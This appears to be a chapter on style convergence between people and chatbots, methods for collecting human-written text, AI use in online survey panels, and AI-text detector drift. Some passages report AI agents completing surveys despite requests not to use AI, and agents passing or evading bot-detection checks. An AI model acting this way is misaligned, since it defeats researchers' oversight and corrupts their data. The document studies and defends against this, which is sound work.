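People tend to pick up the habits of whoever they are talking to, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this convergence. Records of chats between people and models show whether it also happens with a chatbot. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, using up to 5,000 per language. The measure compares how often a reply contains a feature after a message that contained it with how often replies contain it overall:

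convergence = P(reply has the feature | previous message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

If 30 percent of a user's messages contain a negation such as "not", but the share rises to 38 percent for messages that follow a chatbot message with a negation, the score is 0.08, which is about what Blevins found for negation among English-speaking users. The table gives the average English scores for function words (such as pronouns, articles and prepositions) and for common nouns, along with scores from two collections of conversations between people.

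| Who is adapting | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Users writing to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |
| ChatGPT writing to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another. ChatGPT adapted to its users about twice as much on function words and three times as much on nouns, and it also adapted more than they did in the other seven languages. An earlier study, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), had various models fill in turns of existing human conversations and likewise found that the models adapted strongly to the style around them. So much of any resemblance between a user's messages and the chatbot's replies may come from the model copying the user.

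Convergence within a chat is also different from uptake. The scores cover pronouns, negations and frequent nouns, few of which are AI-associated features, and two parties discussing the same subject will share nouns anyway. Users' rates of convergence did not consistently rise as the conversations went on. Blevins points out that steady convergence could still add up to growing similarity, but the transcripts do not show whether users go on to write differently elsewhere. Some users may also have pasted in model-written text, which would make them seem to converge when they had not.

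People may adapt to a partner simply to make themselves understood. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, cite a 2006 experiment in which people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system than when it seemed advanced. People who choose words to help a computer understand them have little reason to keep using those words with anybody else, so lasting change is less likely than the scores from live chats might suggest. People could also adapt less as chatbots become better at understanding them.

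*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's style affects its users by randomly assigning people a warm, encouraging chatbot or a terse one to help them find an embassy on a city map. Both chatbots described the same route. People were more satisfied with the conversation when the chatbot was friendly, but there was little evidence that participants' overall style moved toward their chatbot's, and they aligned with it only on certain features. A short exchange about directions leaves little room for style, so this is weak evidence about people who spend hours a day drafting reports with AI.

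### Experiments on influence beyond copied text

A model can influence text that a person types themselves. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused, usually for about two seconds, an AI assistant suggested how to continue. The researchers had given the assistant an opinion on the question. The software recorded every keystroke and accepted suggestion, so the researchers could separate the text people typed from the text they accepted.

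If the assistant suggested a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the analysis accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted. In interviews with 19 other participants who used the same tool, writers said they felt in full control, but they often began reacting to suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas. The sentences they typed themselves are hard to classify when collecting human text, because no model wrote them but the writers saw a model's suggestions as they worked. Bhat and colleagues measured the spread of topics and opinions, so their results do not show whether people also picked up the assistant's style, or whether any influence lasted after they stopped using it.

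Yakura and colleagues tested people's word choice once the model is gone, though in speech rather than writing. Their 496 participants played a game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and the player had to identify it. For each of nine things, the chatbot always used the same one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After each round, participants described the picture aloud. They used a given word 61 percent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17 percent of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym.

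Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures, with no chatbot present, for an imagined future player. The figures were now 58 and 23 percent, so most of the effect remained. When asked directly which of the two words they preferred, they chose the chatbot's on 63 percent of trials. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

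This is the strongest evidence that people adopt a model's words. Participants gave their descriptions aloud, so they could not paste in AI text, and the words they saw were assigned at random, so existing preferences cannot explain the difference. But the words were everyday synonyms, and the test came minutes after the game, in the same session. Participants were also still describing pictures for another player, so they may have treated the chatbot's words as conventions of the game. Yakura and colleagues note that the effect is about as large as in studies of dialogue between people. The experiment therefore shows that people pick up words from chatbots much as they do from each other, but it does not show whether they would start using words like "meticulous" at work.

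An equivalent test for writing would give some people an AI assistant for several weeks and others none, then have both groups write under supervision without AI. To distinguish lasting adoption from short-term repetition, it would need to count AI-associated features in their writing and test the same people again months later.

### Avoiding words that sound like AI

Podcasts also help explain why well-known AI words disappear, because speakers in conversation have no draft to remove them from. The excess of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then vanished. In the last six months of data, the word was 15 percent rarer than its synthetic control predicted in science and technology podcasts, 30 percent rarer in business podcasts and 35 percent rarer in the general sample. The last figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 57 percent.

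Newer models probably contributed to the fall. When Yakura and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise research abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. With GPT-4o they rose 40-fold, and with GPT-5 they fell to 0.7 times those of the human originals. But if people had only stopped seeing the word in AI text, its use should have returned to the predicted level. Imitation alone could explain a fall to 30 percent below that level only if people had copied GPT-5's habit completely. A more natural explanation is that people avoided the word, deliberately or half-consciously. The decline began as "delve" was becoming famous as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have attracted less attention, and their use in podcasts has stayed above the predicted level.

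Some people adopt words associated with AI while others avoid them, and the two effects can cancel in an average. Suppose everyone starts out using a word at the same rate. If AI leads half of them to say it 40 percent more often and the other half to say it 40 percent less often, its overall frequency stays the same. A flat word count is therefore weak evidence that AI has had no influence. The balance also shifts as people learn which words to avoid. Yakura and colleagues suggest that words associated with AI may come to signal low skill or uncritical use of AI. That would add to the pressure on second-language writers, who often use AI to meet the standards of formal English.

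### Whether models picked up the words from people

Models learn from human writing, so some of the similarity must come from people's influence on models. Anderson and colleagues point out that many AI-associated words were becoming more common before 2022. Models may have learned words that were already spreading, as "touch base" and "awesome" once spread, and people might have kept adopting them without chatbots. Anderson and colleagues' comparison of two periods cannot rule this out, because a word that had been rising steadily since 2015 would also be more common in the later period.

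Yakura and colleagues can address it better, because each synthetic control follows the word's earlier trend. They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in other months, measuring the 18 months after each date. For the 28 dates whose 18-month window ended before the real release, the most favoured words showed essentially no acceleration. The acceleration appeared only once the window reached the real release, and it was greatest for a date in September 2023. A fashion that was already spreading would have to speed up at just that time to produce the same pattern. Models could have amplified a trend that people started, but they would still have changed how people speak.

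People whose English always resembled AI writing, such as Olang', raise the level of AI-associated features in a collection without causing any change over time. Researchers who compare the same writers before and after 2022 would therefore not conclude that these people had adopted AI style. Researchers who compare chatbot users with non-users could easily make that mistake, since people who like a formal, polished style may also be more willing to use a tool that produces it. Changes in who contributes to a collection can also be mistaken for adoption. For example, if a forum attracts more second-language writers whose schooling favoured formal English, its vocabulary could move toward AI output without anybody changing how they write.

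### How much of the change in writing could be uptake

Brief contact with a chatbot changes which words people use in speech a few minutes later, and ChatGPT's release very probably made some of the words it uses often more common in English-language podcasts, at least for a while. The available results give only a rough idea of how large the effect on writing might be.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as expected in 2024. If researchers had taken up the word only as strongly as science podcasters took up "delve", it would have appeared in 1.44 times as many. Researchers may well encounter more AI text than podcasters do, but even an effect ten times as strong would have raised the figure to just 5.4. Kobak and colleagues' assumption that direct AI use far outweighs people's own adoption of AI vocabulary therefore looks reasonable for conspicuous words in abstracts.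 It is less secure for common words. "Significant" became 17 percent more frequent in the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, and a similar rise in people's own prose could account for a large part of a modest excess in written text.

News is harder to interpret. The average excess in Juzek's news data was only about 20 percent, close to the 23 percent rise in podcasts. Journalists' own adoption of these words could explain all of it, but so could a little undisclosed AI use. If a model uses the words ten times as often as journalists do, it would need to have written only about 2 percent of the text to produce that excess. Anyone using recent news as a human reference sample therefore needs to know whether journalists used AI to write it.

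## Obtaining writing and answers known to come from people

Anyone collecting a human reference sample needs evidence of how the writer produced each text. That evidence can be a date before ChatGPT's release, supervision during the writing, a keystroke log, an agreement with a hired writer, or just the writer's word.

Even a text proven to be written by a person may have been influenced by AI. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) use the term "residual spillover" for the effect of earlier contact with AI on answers that people later give without using it. This includes both adopting and avoiding AI-like wording, and supervision cannot rule out either. Only texts from before November 2022 are largely free of such effects, but they are weak evidence of how people write now.

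### Comparing the options

| Source of text | Cost | Certainty that a person wrote it | How well it represents present-day writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive from before November 2022 | Low | Very high, if the copy is that old | Poorly |
| Supervised writing | High | High | Well, for people who can attend and for short tasks |
| Remote writing with keystroke records | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Well, for people who use the recruitment platform |
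| Hired writers | Moderate to high | Depends on the checks | Only partly, because the group is small and skilled |
| Participants' own word | Very low | Low | Well, but with an unknown amount of AI text |

In an archive, the date a copy was saved matters more than the date of publication, because an author can revise a 2019 web page with a chatbot in 2025. Archives also rarely record a writer's first language or schooling.

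Supervision costs far more. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 Middlebury College undergraduates study a technical topic in a computer lab in spring 2025 and write an essay of about 500 words. Almost all returned about a week later to write another. Two proctors watched each lab. Attendance payments and prizes came to about $63 per student, not counting staff. Participants could instead be supervised by video call, but Rilla and colleagues suggest having them answer aloud, which produces speech instead of writing. Supervised writing also differs from ordinary writing, since few people write an essay in 20 minutes without looking anything up.

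Hired writers can work at home for longer, but a contract doesn't stop them from using a model. One researcher quoted in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) prefers to use a small in-house group and regularly spot-checks their work. That makes undisclosed AI use easier to notice, but a few experienced writers cannot represent the public.

### AI flags in a supervised classroom

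Contractor and Reyes' experiment shows that a detector's result is hard to interpret even when researchers supervise the writing. For the first essay, they allowed about half of the students to use AI and forbade the rest, the control group, from doing so. Pangram, a commercial detector, still labelled 6.6 percent of the control group's text as AI-generated.

Contractor and Reyes give three possible explanations for the flagged text from control students. Some students may have used AI secretly, the detector may have made mistakes, or some students may naturally write in a style that resembles AI text, which would also produce false positives but with a known cause. The detector's output would be the same in every case. The share of the students' own writing that it mislabelled could therefore range from zero, if secret AI use explains all of the flagged text, to 6.6 percent, if the students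 wrote all of it themselves.

Only about 1 percent of the control students later admitted using AI. When the same group wrote the second essay, without online resources, Pangram flagged just 0.3 percent of the text. A stable personal style should have appeared in both essays, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 6.6 percent. But the tasks differed, since students had web access and 35 minutes for the first essay, and reading reference pages may have made their prose more formal. The control group also had Google open, and its search results can include AI-written summaries, so some students may have used AI text without meaning to break the rule.

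Some students who were allowed AI used it mainly to explain concepts rather than to do the work for them. Pangram flagged 21.3 percent of their text. They may have copied phrases, or their own prose may have resembled what they had just read. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI had no detectably higher share of flagged text than the control group. There was therefore no sign that one session had a lasting effect on style, though the experiment cannot rule out an effect from years of exposure.

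### How often paid participants use AI

Researchers often collect human answers through websites that pay people to complete studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured AI use on one of these sites, Prolific, from workers' ChatGPT histories rather than from a detector or the workers' memories. They linked the histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to the 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 cases, a worker had sent ChatGPT a message while a task was open. A language model classified these cases by whether ChatGPT had helped to answer the task. Its classifications matched a human coder's in 88 of 100 randomly chosen cases.

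ChatGPT supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 percent. The rate did not detectably rise over the three years. Although 68 percent of the workers used ChatGPT this way at least once, 5 percent of them made 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Without those 21 people, the rate would have been 0.40 percent. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend checking both individual answers and workers' records across many studies.

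The 1 percent figure is probably too low for someone collecting prose. It covers all kinds of studies, including those in which people only click on answers. About 4,080 of the assisted submissions involved free-form answers. If a fifth of all submissions had asked for such answers, the rate of assistance among that fifth would be about 3 percent. Sehgal and colleagues also didn't count submissions in which ChatGPT only polished or translated a worker's own answer. That makes sense for a study of opinions, but the model's wording would still contaminate a sample of human style. Three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues didn't collect. On the other hand, they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who may use AI on studies more than the average Prolific worker does.

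Other studies report much higher figures. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, in summer 2025. They suspected AI use by 8 percent of the Prolific participants and 83.7 percent of those on Mechanical Turk. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers on a 2023 text-summarising task used a language model.

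Xu and Malkin's results show that the platform matters a great deal, since they used the same survey and entry requirements on both sites. About 41 percent of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The task also matters, because a summarising task gives participants a text to paste into a chatbot and requires the kind of text that chatbots write well. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) likewise finds that contamination varies with the research setting, and that reported AI use approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work.

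The studies also differ in the unit they count and in how they define AI use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, the rate is 1 percent of submissions, or 68 percent of workers if one counts everyone who ever used AI. Xu and Malkin count a participant if even one written answer seems to involve AI, including help with grammar. Before applying a published rate to a new collection, a researcher should check that the platform, task, unit of counting and definition of AI use match.

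### What participants say about their AI use

Self-reports miss much of this use. Sehgal and colleagues also asked a broader group of Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3 percent said yes. About 63 percent of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those regular users behaved like the 408 whose histories were available, at least 43 percent of all workers would have used AI on a study. Part of the gap may exist because the 408 had made about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use AI.

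Fear of being caught may not be the main reason for the low figure of 11.3 percent. Sehgal and colleagues gave other workers lists of statements and asked only how many were true. Some lists included a statement about having used AI on a study, so the difference in average counts between lists with and without it gives the share of workers for whom it was true, without revealing anyone's answer. This method gave 14.2 percent, which is not significantly different from 11.3 percent. Some workers may have forgotten a few uses among hundreds of tasks.

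Rates of admitted AI use also vary between surveys. Zulkey (2024) reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, although the researchers suspected five of them. It still makes sense to ask, since asking takes little effort and an admission is useful, but a denial is only weak evidence that a person didn't use AI.

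### Keystroke and copy-paste records

A web page can record when a participant types, copies, pastes or switches to another window. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if someone copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. They also suspected anyone who pasted at least once per open-ended question, which can catch people who send a chatbot a screenshot instead of copying the text. They counted anyone who admitted using AI as well.

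A single copy or paste is weak evidence that someone didn't write their own answer. Rilla and colleagues found that 45 percent of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, but some may have been looking up a word or moving their own text. Even Xu and Malkin's stricter rules would wrongly flag a person who copies a question into a word processor, writes an answer there and pastes it back. The rules would also miss someone who reads an answer on a phone and retypes it. A typing record is strong but incomplete evidence of who composed the text, because it only shows how the text entered the page.

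Blocking paste can lead to worse data. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4 percent of responses were low-quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question, and 13.7 percent had no keystroke data, possibly because participants had disabled the recording script. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving paste enabled and recording its use.

Some AI agents can open and fill in a survey on their own. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, while Anthropic's Claude entered text without producing normal keyboard events, so both left unusual records. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts and Google's Gemini refused every time, but Perplexity completed 7 of 30. A request not to use AI can therefore stop some agents, though their behaviour may have changed since.

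Typing records help less with multiple-choice answers, which appeared in about half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check based on agreement between workers. A researcher has a model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, workers gain points when their answers to the same question match and lose points when their answers to different questions match. Workers who copy the model give one answer throughout the group, so their gains and losses cancel. Workers who judge each question themselves tend to agree more on the same question than on different ones. The check works best against people who copy or guess some of their answers, and it can fail if they combine their own judgement with the model's.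 An honest person with unusual opinions could also score poorly, so a low score should not lead to automatic exclusion.

### The dispute over AI in online surveys

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that completed surveys and passed his tests for inattentive or automated participants. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets, because some response times looked unusual. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but maintained that such studies are vulnerable.

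In February 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued from typing speed and pasting on one platform that contamination was already substantial. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick projected that AI assistance in 4.4 percent of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. To have that effect, the assisted responses would have to differ from the rest by about 52 points on average. With the same difference, the error would be about half a point if AI assisted only 1 percent of responses.

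Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work confuses people who consult a chatbot with agents that complete surveys. They add that an agent working alone would also need a credible account history and would have to evade the platform's monitoring, neither of which Westwood's demonstration tested. They think Westwood and Frederick's rate is probably inflated, because there is no sign that the pair took the usual steps to prevent or filter out AI use. They also criticise the pair for not publishing the questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. PNAS, which had published Westwood's work, rejected the reply. One of the critics, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise it.

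In *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon told Retraction Watch that media coverage of Westwood's agent had been "a bit hyperbolic". He reported that Prolific's own checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few human surveys, the true rate of wrongly flagged human responses could still be over 2 percent. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood argues that the technology to verify human participation exists but the will to use it is missing.

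A later comparison of seven platforms supports the critics in the case of Prolific, but shows serious problems elsewhere. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people supervised in person, then kept the five that caught many agents and few people. In the supervised group, 2.4 percent failed at least one test, compared with 6.0 percent of Prolific participants and 41.0 percent of those on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the supervised group was not statistically significant.

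The tests could still have missed some sophisticated agents. They never caught one built with full knowledge of the tests, but running it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid only $1. Cheaper models could make such an agent profitable. The tests may also miss people who use a chatbot for help with a few answers, so the 6.0 percent does not contradict or confirm Sehgal and colleagues' 1 percent.

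A suspicious answer may also come from a person. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman describes people who know little English and enter surveys from other countries for money. Their answers are human but don't belong in a sample of American adults, for example. Anyone collecting answers therefore needs to check both who the participants are and whether a model helped them.

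### Why discarding answers by style biases the sample

Researchers often judge whether AI wrote a participant's answer by how it sounds. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers online, and 44 of those had noticed AI-generated ones. Of the 44, 63.6 percent named AI-like style as a sign, 56.8 percent had excluded answers they attributed to AI, and only 11.4 percent had used an automated detector.

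Finishing unusually fast was an equally common sign, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than everybody else, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. The difference could be due to chance. Judging by style worked better but still produced errors. Two raters did not suspect 11 participants whose copying, pasting or admissions suggested AI use, and they wrongly suspected six others who showed no such evidence. Those six were mostly on Prolific. Where AI use is rare, a larger share of the people who sound like AI will not have used it.

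Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers, of which people wrote 960 without help and a model wrote 40. If 96 of the human answers and 30 of the model's sound like AI, discarding all of these lowers the share of AI text from 4 percent to about 1 percent. But people wrote about three quarters of the 126 discarded answers. The filter that Ren and colleagues applied to abstracts has the same drawback, because it also removes text by people whose own style sounds like AI.

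The removals may also affect some groups more than others. If 200 of the 960 people write in a second language and account for 50 of the 96 human answers removed, their share of the human sample drops from 21 to 17 percent. The sample would also underrepresent people like Olang', whose schooling taught them formal English, and people who have picked up AI style. A detector tested on the remaining answers would seem fairer than it is, because the test would leave out people whose writing it is most likely to flag as AI.

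Velutharambath and colleagues advise filtering cautiously and comparing the results before and after. That comparison shows whether filtering changes a finding, but not why. The finding may change because filtering removed AI answers or because it removed certain people's answers. To tell which, researchers need evidence about how each discarded answer was written and information about its writer.

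### A collection protocol

1. Decide what the sample should represent. To study writing without the influence of chatbots, use copies saved before November 2022. To study how people write now, collect new texts and keep those that show uptake.

2. Tell participants which kinds of help they may use, with examples covering spelling correction, translation, rewording and drafting, and ask them to agree to the rules.

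3. Set recruitment targets for characteristics such as age, first language and schooling. Verify participants' identities, and ask how often they use chatbots.

4. Give the same task to a smaller group under supervision. This shows how often each check wrongly flags people who are working alone. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues rejected some tests because more than 16 percent of their supervised participants failed them.

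5. With participants' consent, record typing, pasting and window switches. Leave paste enabled, and try the recording software on a few AI agents first.

6. Afterwards, ask which tools people used and what for. Promise that the answer won't affect their pay, and keep that promise.

7. Set the exclusion rules before reading any answers. Exclude a text on evidence of how the person produced it, such as a copied question followed by a long pasted reply. Label uncertain cases and keep them, and do not exclude anyone for style alone.

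8. Analyse the data with and without the uncertain cases. Check whether the exclusions fell more heavily on some groups, such as second-language writers.

For each text, researchers should record the date of writing, the exact instructions, the time allowed and the tools available. They should also record the writer's language background, usual AI use and any help received, including whether that help changed the wording or the content. If participants agree, researchers should save drafts and keystroke records, which others can later use to check a disputed text. For an archived text, they should note when the copy was saved.

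For the collection as a whole, researchers should record where and how they recruited people, how many took part and how many each rule excluded. They should also record the version of every detector or other check, and its error rate in the supervised group. They should keep the excluded texts in a separate file with the reasons for excluding them, since texts that can't be used to study opinions may still be useful for studying AI-assisted writing.

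## Testing a detector on human writing that keeps changing

Every detector depends on a sample of earlier human writing, at least to decide which scores count as AI. When people start to write differently, the rise in its false-positive rate depends on how the detector works and how their writing has changed.

### Detectors that measure predictability

Many detectors run a text through a language model and measure how well the model predicts it. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is low when the model expects the words and high when they surprise it. The model gives each token a probability *p* based on the text before it, and for a text of *n* tokens

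perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. This is the same perplexity as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If a writer picks less likely tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.04, the perplexity is 10. Language models tend to generate tokens to which they assign high probability, so a detector of this kind labels a text as AI-written if its perplexity is below a threshold.

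Some detectors also measure *burstiness*, or how much the surprise varies across the text. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the commercial detector GPTZero uses both perplexity and burstiness. Another detector, Binoculars, uses a ratio of perplexities from two models.

Changes in how people write can push these scores in either direction. Say the threshold is 8, and the nurse's forum answer would have scored 9 in 2021. If she has since replaced a few unusual words with ones that are common in AI text, it might score 7, and the detector would flag it. Her evenly balanced sentences would also make the answer look more like AI writing, because they reduce burstiness. But if she mentions a new drug that wasn't in the scoring model's training data, the model will give the name a low probability, which makes her answer look more human. If the developer then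 switches to a scoring model trained on more recent text, everyone's scores will change again and the detector will need a new threshold.

Some human prose has always been predictable. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written, and the essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity. Second-language writers may rely on a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions. Schnell warns that the figure may not apply to current detectors, but the cause still matters because people who pick up AI writing habits could become more predictable in the same way.

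### Detectors that learn from old text and its rewrites

Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Ren and colleagues produced the AI examples for their classifiers by having a language model summarise each human abstract, write a new abstract from the summary and check the grammar. The original and the rewrite cover the same subject, so the classifier has to learn differences in how they are written. It scores each text between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it until originals score near 0 and rewrites near 1.

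Training rewards the classifier only for separating these two sets of texts, and there may be many ways to do that. Suppose the rewrites have longer sentences than the originals and use "crucial" more often. One classifier might rely on sentence length and another on "crucial", and both could sort the training texts perfectly. If people later take up "crucial", only the second classifier starts flagging honest writers. The developer cannot tell from the old texts which kind of classifier they have.

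Pangram, the company behind the detector of that name, says it reduces false positives by running its classifier on large datasets, finding human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, adding them to the training data and retraining. It reports that the false-positive rate is near zero after several rounds. This works for old text because the date establishes that a person wrote it. If the classifier flags a forum answer from 2026, the company would need other evidence to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

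Errors can also pass from one detector to another. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, trained a detector called ProseLens on a million web documents. Nobody knew who had written the documents, so the labels came from Pangram. If Pangram mislabels the writing of people who have adopted AI style, ProseLens learns to make the same mistake.

A general-purpose chatbot can act as a detector without special training if someone asks it who wrote a text. Its answer then depends on what it learned about human writing from its training data, which also stops at some date.

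### The limit on accuracy

The total variation distance (TV) applies to whole texts as well as to single words. For whole texts, it is the largest difference between the share of human texts and the share of AI texts that fall in any one set of possible texts.

A detector picks out one such set, namely the texts it labels as human. Suppose these include 85 percent of human texts and 25 percent of AI texts. The difference is 0.60. The detector is right about 85 percent of the human texts and 75 percent of the AI texts, so its balanced accuracy is 80 percent. For any detector,

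balanced accuracy = (1 + difference)/2

The difference between a detector's true and false positive rates cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text, so its balanced accuracy cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2. If TV is 0.6, the best possible detector can reach only 80 percent balanced accuracy.

This limit depends on how large TV is, and the evidence for ordinary AI text suggests that it is large, so the limit does not show that detection is failing now. By the same formula, if a detector reaches a balanced accuracy of *a*, TV must be at least 2*a* − 1. In a test by Ren and colleagues, Pangram reached 98 percent on research abstracts and ordinary AI rewrites of them, so TV between those two kinds of text was at least 0.96, apart from sampling error.

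Detectors can also be more accurate on longer texts. In the earlier example, a detector that looked only for "crucial" could reach a balanced accuracy of 60 percent on one paragraph. If the word occurs independently in each paragraph, ten paragraphs raise TV from 0.20 to 0.67 and the limit on balanced accuracy to about 83 percent. Schnell points out that extra text never lowers the best possible accuracy but does not always raise it.

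One TV value can hide large differences between writers. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a child sitting an exam write very differently. AI text also varies with the model and prompt. For people like Olang', whose formal English resembles AI text, TV could be much smaller than for the average writer.

A detector can also fail long before human and AI text become indistinguishable. Even when the two are still easy to tell apart, a detector trained on old examples may misplace the boundary between them. Retraining could fix that, but it can't separate texts that have become the same.

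### Training on 2010 and testing on 2020

Ren and colleagues wanted to measure how changes in human writing affect detectors, but they had no large collection of recent text that was certain to be human. They therefore used older text and imagined that chatbots had spread after 2010, so that a developer could trust text to be human only if it dated from that year or earlier. They then tested detectors on abstracts written as late as 2020, which were almost certainly written by people.

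They sampled 10,000 research abstracts from every second year between 2010 and 2020, and had four language models rewrite them. Their standard detector was DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained on 2,500 human and 2,500 rewritten abstracts. For each year they tested it, one sentence at a time, on 2,000 other abstracts, half of them human. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data. They also tested two versions that adapted to unlabelled text from the test year.

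| Detector | Human sentences labelled correctly, 2010 | Human sentences labelled correctly, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2010 text only | 85.9% | 73.4% | −12.5 |
| Adapted, with no labelled human text | 90.2% | 89.8% | −0.4 |
| Adapted, with labelled human text from 2010 | 91.1% | 85.9% | −5.2 |

As human writing drifted, the standard detector's false-positive rate rose from 14.1 to 26.6 percent of sentences. The drift also raised estimates of how much text AI had written.

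The rates themselves don't apply to commercial detectors, which use far more training data and usually classify longer passages. The experiment also doesn't separate changes in style from changes in subject matter or in the mix of research fields. Training on rewrites should stop a detector from treating a subject as a sign of AI, but a new subject brings terms that the detector has never seen in human or AI text, so it may weigh them almost arbitrarily.

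All of this drift happened before ChatGPT, when people had no chatbot style to pick up, so the experiment shows how a detector goes out of date but not how much today's detectors have worsened. Picking up chatbot style makes human writing more like the texts a detector has learned to flag, so it could hurt detection more than an equally large change in another direction. But a detector trained on many kinds of human writing may handle changes that would make one trained on 2,500 abstracts fail. Dividing 12.5 points by ten years would therefore be a poor estimate of the yearly decline in 2026.

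### Adapting a detector to unlabelled text

The adapted versions use the fact that a developer can always produce fresh AI text, by having models rewrite current abstracts. What the developer lacks is current text that is known to be human. A technique called *positive-unlabelled learning* makes do with known AI text and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI text. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the known AI sentences from the mixture.
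2. Use the highest scores to estimate how much of the mixture is AI. Suppose 40 percent of the known AI sentences score above 0.9, and 20 percent of the mixture does. If only AI sentences score that high, AI must have written about half of the mixture.
3. Set aside the highest-scoring half of the mixture, treat the rest as human, and train the classifier again.
4. Repeat the estimate and the training until the classifier settles.

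The second adapted version also learns from labelled human abstracts from 2010. It lost more accuracy by 2020 than the version without them, perhaps because the old examples kept it fitted to 2010 writing.

The comparison with the standard detector somewhat overstates the benefit of adaptation, because both adapted versions were already ahead in 2010, before any drift, and the second trained on more text. A fairer measure is how much each detector declined, and the first adapted version barely changed. However, Ren and colleagues found that it was worse at detecting AI text, so adaptation solved only part of the problem.

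The technique also assumes that human and AI text are still separable and that the highest scores belong almost entirely to AI text. The known AI text must resemble the AI text in the mixture. This was easy to arrange in the experiment, where the same four models wrote both, but forum members may use models and prompts that the developer has never tried. Adaptation also requires a large batch of texts, so a teacher with one suspicious essay could not use it. The first adapted version in the experiment used an unlabelled mixture of 2,500 abstracts, half of them AI-written.

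If uptake makes the nurse's answer resemble the known AI text, the answer will get a high score, and step 3 will set it aside along with the real AI text. The classifier then never learns to treat such writing as human. Adaptation should work well when people write about new subjects or adopt conventions that models don't share, but it will probably help much less when they adopt the models' own habits.

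### Tests on writing from before ChatGPT

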